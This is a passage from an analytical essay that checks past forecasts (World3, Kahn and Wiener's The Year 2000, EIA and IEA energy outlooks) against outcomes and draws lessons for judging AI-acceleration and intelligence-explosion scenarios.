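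Her 20% limit on error in a variable's level is also easy to meet when the variable changes slowly. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which she used to measure welfare, rose by about 22% between 1990 and 2018. A forecast of no change over those 28 years would have been 18% too low, which is within her limit.

Herrington compared the scenarios only with one another, not with a simple extrapolation, which is easy to make for population. In 1972, the world had about 3.8 billion people and was adding about 76 million a year. A straight line from there reaches 7.5 billion in 2020, 4% below the true figure of 7.8 billion and slightly closer than any of the four scenarios. Assuming constant growth of 2% a year, however, would have given almost 10 billion.

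*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted World3's inputs to fit recent data better. The recalibrated model still collapses, but from higher peaks that come a few years later. It uses the same equations that produce the collapse in the original, so it doesn't test the collapse independently. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) note that the model's assumptions about resources and pollution, which cause the collapse, are hard to check with the available data. World GDP grew by a little over 3% in 2025. That fits poorly with a model in which industrial output falls from the mid-2020s, but much better with one that peaks a few years later.

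### The year 2000 as seen from 1967

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener based *The Year 2000* on a "surprise-free" projection. In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a collection of papers by several forecasters, they explain that this is the future that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility, and add that 33 years without surprises would be very surprising. The modal scenario behind *AI 2027* is much like a surprise-free projection.

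| | Forecast for 2000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 6.4 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Population of China | 1.3 billion | About 1.3 billion |
| Population of India | 1.0 billion | About 1.1 billion |
| US output, in 1965 dollars | $1,500–4,000 billion, probably near the top | About $2,300 billion |
| US output per head, in 1965 dollars | Under $5,000 to over $15,000 | About $8,100 |

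Kahn and Wiener published a "naive" projection of world population that simply continued existing trends. It gave 7.2 billion, which was about 17% too high. The figure they reached by their own judgement was clearly better, at about 4% too high.

For US output, by contrast, extending the long-run trend gives a more accurate figure than the top of Kahn and Wiener's range, near which they put their best estimate of total output. Output per head was $3,560 in 1965, and its long-run growth rate was about 1.9% a year. Extending that rate to 2000 gives $6,900, which is 15% too low, while the top of their range is about 85% too high per head. They seem to have given too much weight to the boom of the early 1960s. Total output at the top of the range grows by 5.1% a year, but actual growth was 3.5%. At those steady rates, the forecast is 17% too high after ten years and 75% too high after 35.

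Kahn and Wiener projected China's population almost exactly, but they left out the largest economic change, China's rapid growth. They listed an "economically dynamic China, with 10 per cent annual growth" among the surprises that their projection excluded. Official figures show that China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year between 1980 and 2000. Kahn and Wiener also listed the Soviet Union and East Germany among the advanced economies of 2000, although neither existed by then.

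How accurate a projection looks also depends on when it is graded. Kahn and Wiener's expectation of a "second rise of Japan" would have looked much better in 1991 than in 2000. Japan's GDP rose from 37% of the American level in 1960 to 78% in 1991, then fell to 63% by 2000, according to The Globalist's *The U.S.-China Race*.

One of the best forecasts in *Toward the Year 2000* came from the oceanographer Roger Revelle, who expected the air to contain about 25% more carbon dioxide in 2000 than in 1900. The real increase was about 24%. Revelle described his forecast as pure extrapolation. He could only give a range from a few tenths of a degree to three or four degrees for the effect on temperature, because that forecast depended on understanding cause and effect. Similarly, GDP figures in AI scenarios depend more on assumptions about cause and effect than compute figures do.

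### One hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener also listed 100 technical innovations they expected by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one as "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?". About 45% had an average rating of "Okay" or better, which counted as correct. The futurist Andy Hines later scored the list and found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% were close.

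About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but in each of the other fields, fewer than half were. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication technology was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and continued to do so.

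Not every trend continues, though. The economist John Kay argues that anyone who had projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more progress than occurred. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends is useful, but forecasters in 1967 had to guess which trends would last. The trends in AI compute and chip efficiency are probably the closest modern equivalent to the ones that lasted.

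Kahn and Wiener appear to have been very overconfident. They listed 100 innovations and said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that each had a great likelihood of arriving by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers a more charitable reading, that "great likelihood" meant something like 65–90%. He rejects it because the book also lists "less likely" innovations with odds that could be as high as 83%, and the 100 must have been likelier than those.

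If they gave each innovation a 92.5% chance and 45% of the innovations happened, their average squared error was 0.47. Giving every item 50% would have produced an error of 0.25. On computers and communication alone, the same 92.5% would have produced an error of about 0.18, so they were only modestly overconfident there.

A 45% success rate may still have been respectable for such a bold list. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts about the same innovations in 1967. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is the nearest comparison. It found that fewer than half of earlier American predictions had come true or were on the way. It also found that predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

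### Official energy outlooks

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) uses a large computer model to project American energy production, use and prices. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the main projections since 1994 with what happened. Its comparisons for particular ways of generating electricity start with the 2007 edition.

| | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
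|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 7% | 71% |
| Total energy use | 9% | 81% |
| Gas-fired electricity | 20% | 8% |
| Wind electricity | 29% | 16% |
| Solar electricity | 46% | 20% |
| Crude oil price, after inflation | 46% | 33% |
| Coal-fired electricity | 49% | 98% |
| Net petroleum imports | 488% | 74% |

EIA's projections were most accurate for totals that change slowly, because cars, boilers and factories last for years. They were much less accurate about the sources of electricity. The model makes generation match demand each year, so when it projected too little gas, wind and solar power, it had to project more of something else, and it usually projected too much coal. Matching generation to demand kept the figures consistent, but it also spread errors from one figure to another.

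EIA doesn't test its model against a simple extrapolation, and the result would depend on which extrapolation it chose. Americans used about as much energy in 2021 as in 2000, so a forecast of no change made in 2000 would have missed by much less than EIA's average error of 9%. Extending the growth of the 1990s, which probably looked more sensible in 2000, would have given a figure for 2021 that was about 40% too high.

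The percentage error for petroleum imports is enormous partly because the actual figure was small. If imports are forecast at 8 million barrels a day and turn out to be half a million, the error is 1,500%. But the editions from 1998 to 2018 also all projected that the United States would be a net importer in 2020, and it became a net exporter in late 2019, after a shale oil boom.

EIA's projections of net petroleum imports were accurate while the main causes of imports changed little, and they failed when one of those causes changed. The *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, which EIA published in 2006, gives average errors of only 4–6% for these projections, so a reader that year could reasonably have concluded that EIA understood imports well.

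EIA's projections of GDP growth, which come from an outside firm, were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year. An error of that size lasting 20 years would make GDP about 17% too high or too low. This is a useful minimum for the uncertainty in a scenario's 2045 GDP, since the United States had no economic change as large as an intelligence explosion in the years those projections covered.

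### Why the outlooks kept missing solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries, made a similar mistake about solar power worldwide. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions of one of the IEA's scenarios with events. In each edition, the IEA projects that annual additions of solar capacity will stay close to their latest level. By the following year, actual additions have grown, so the IEA starts from a higher level and again projects little change.

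Two simple extrapolations from 2010 would both have been far off for solar additions in 2024. The world added about 17 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2010 and, according to pv magazine, 593 gigawatts in 2024. A forecast that additions would stay at the 2010 level would have been too low by a factor of 35. Additions had grown by roughly 50% a year in the decade before 2010, and continuing at that rate gives about 5,000 gigawatts in 2024, which is too high by a factor of eight. The growth forecast is closer and gets the direction right.

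By late 2022, the IEA expected 76% more growth in renewable energy than it had two years earlier, according to Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*. Yet TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that solar additions in the agency's 2025 outlook average 540 to 650 gigawatts a year up to 2035, which is again nearly flat from the 2024 level. The forecast could be right this time, since annual additions can't keep growing forever.

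Some of the error comes from the agencies' assumptions. EIA's main projection assumes that laws stay as they are, so tax credits for wind and solar power end on the date in the law, but Congress extended them several times. The projection is therefore conditional, and EIA says that it isn't a statement of what will happen. Many readers still use it as one, and a forecaster who knew about earlier extensions could have predicted better by expecting further extensions.

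The IEA's yearly updates didn't solve the problem because they corrected the level but not the growth. Moving an AI scenario's dates could repeat this mistake if the shape of the projected path is wrong.

### How errors grow with distance

The table shows how quickly forecasts get worse further into the future, using EIA's errors for gas-fired electricity in the eight editions from 2015 to 2022. Year 0 is the first year in each edition and is usually over by the time EIA publishes that edition.

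| Years ahead | Average error | Number of editions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8 |
| 1 | 8% | 7 |
| 2 | 7% | 6 |
| 3 | 11% | 5 |
| 4 | 19% | 4 |
| 5 | 26% | 3 |
| 6 | 29% | 2 |
| 7 | 29% | 1 |

The later rows rely on few editions, all of which projected too little gas. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out over time. A forecaster who is within 8% for next year can still be off by more than 25% five years ahead.

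Studies of larger collections of forecasts disagree about whether accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and that quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Mullins, in a report on long-term forecasts, found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of up to 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. People may choose slower-moving subjects when they look further ahead, which would hide any loss of accuracy over longer periods. Mullins also found that trend analysis was more accurate than expert opinion, and that forecasts about the economy were the least accurate.

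### How soon an acceleration would become visible

World3's scenarios stay close together for decades because the processes that separate them build up slowly. A steady and an accelerating path for AI can stay close for the same reason. On the steady path, for example, the length of task AI can complete might double every six months. The accelerating path described earlier starts at the same speed, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the task length reaches infinity after five years.

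The last column starts from even odds and assumes that a single measurement falls exactly on the accelerating path. The measurement error comes from METR's range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Months from the start | Accelerating path divided by steady path | Probability that growth is accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.1 | 50% |
| 18 | 1.3 | 52% |
| 24 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 36 | 6.5 | 98% |
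| 48 | 155 | Almost 100% |

For two years, a measurement that exactly matches either the accelerating or the steady path is only very weak evidence for that path over the other. The evidence then becomes strong within about a year, when the accelerating path has only two years left before its mathematical limit. Several measurements would help, but less so if they all use the same tasks. In practice, forecasters also have to estimate the first doubling time from the same data, which makes the two paths even harder to tell apart.

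If companies used the new AI mainly for their own research, the two paths would take even longer to diverge in GDP. A scenario with 2.5% growth until 2029 and 30% afterwards has the same GDP until 2029 as one with 2.5% throughout, so correct GDP figures up to that year would give no reason to prefer either.

Testing a projection earlier requires measuring the process that is supposed to cause the change. Herrington tracked the shares of world GDP spent on health and education partly because, in World3, industry draws resources away from such services as it runs into limits. For an intelligence explosion, the comparable measure is how much AI speeds up AI research, which should diverge before GDP does. METR's range for Anthropic is still too wide to determine how fast the later acceleration will be.
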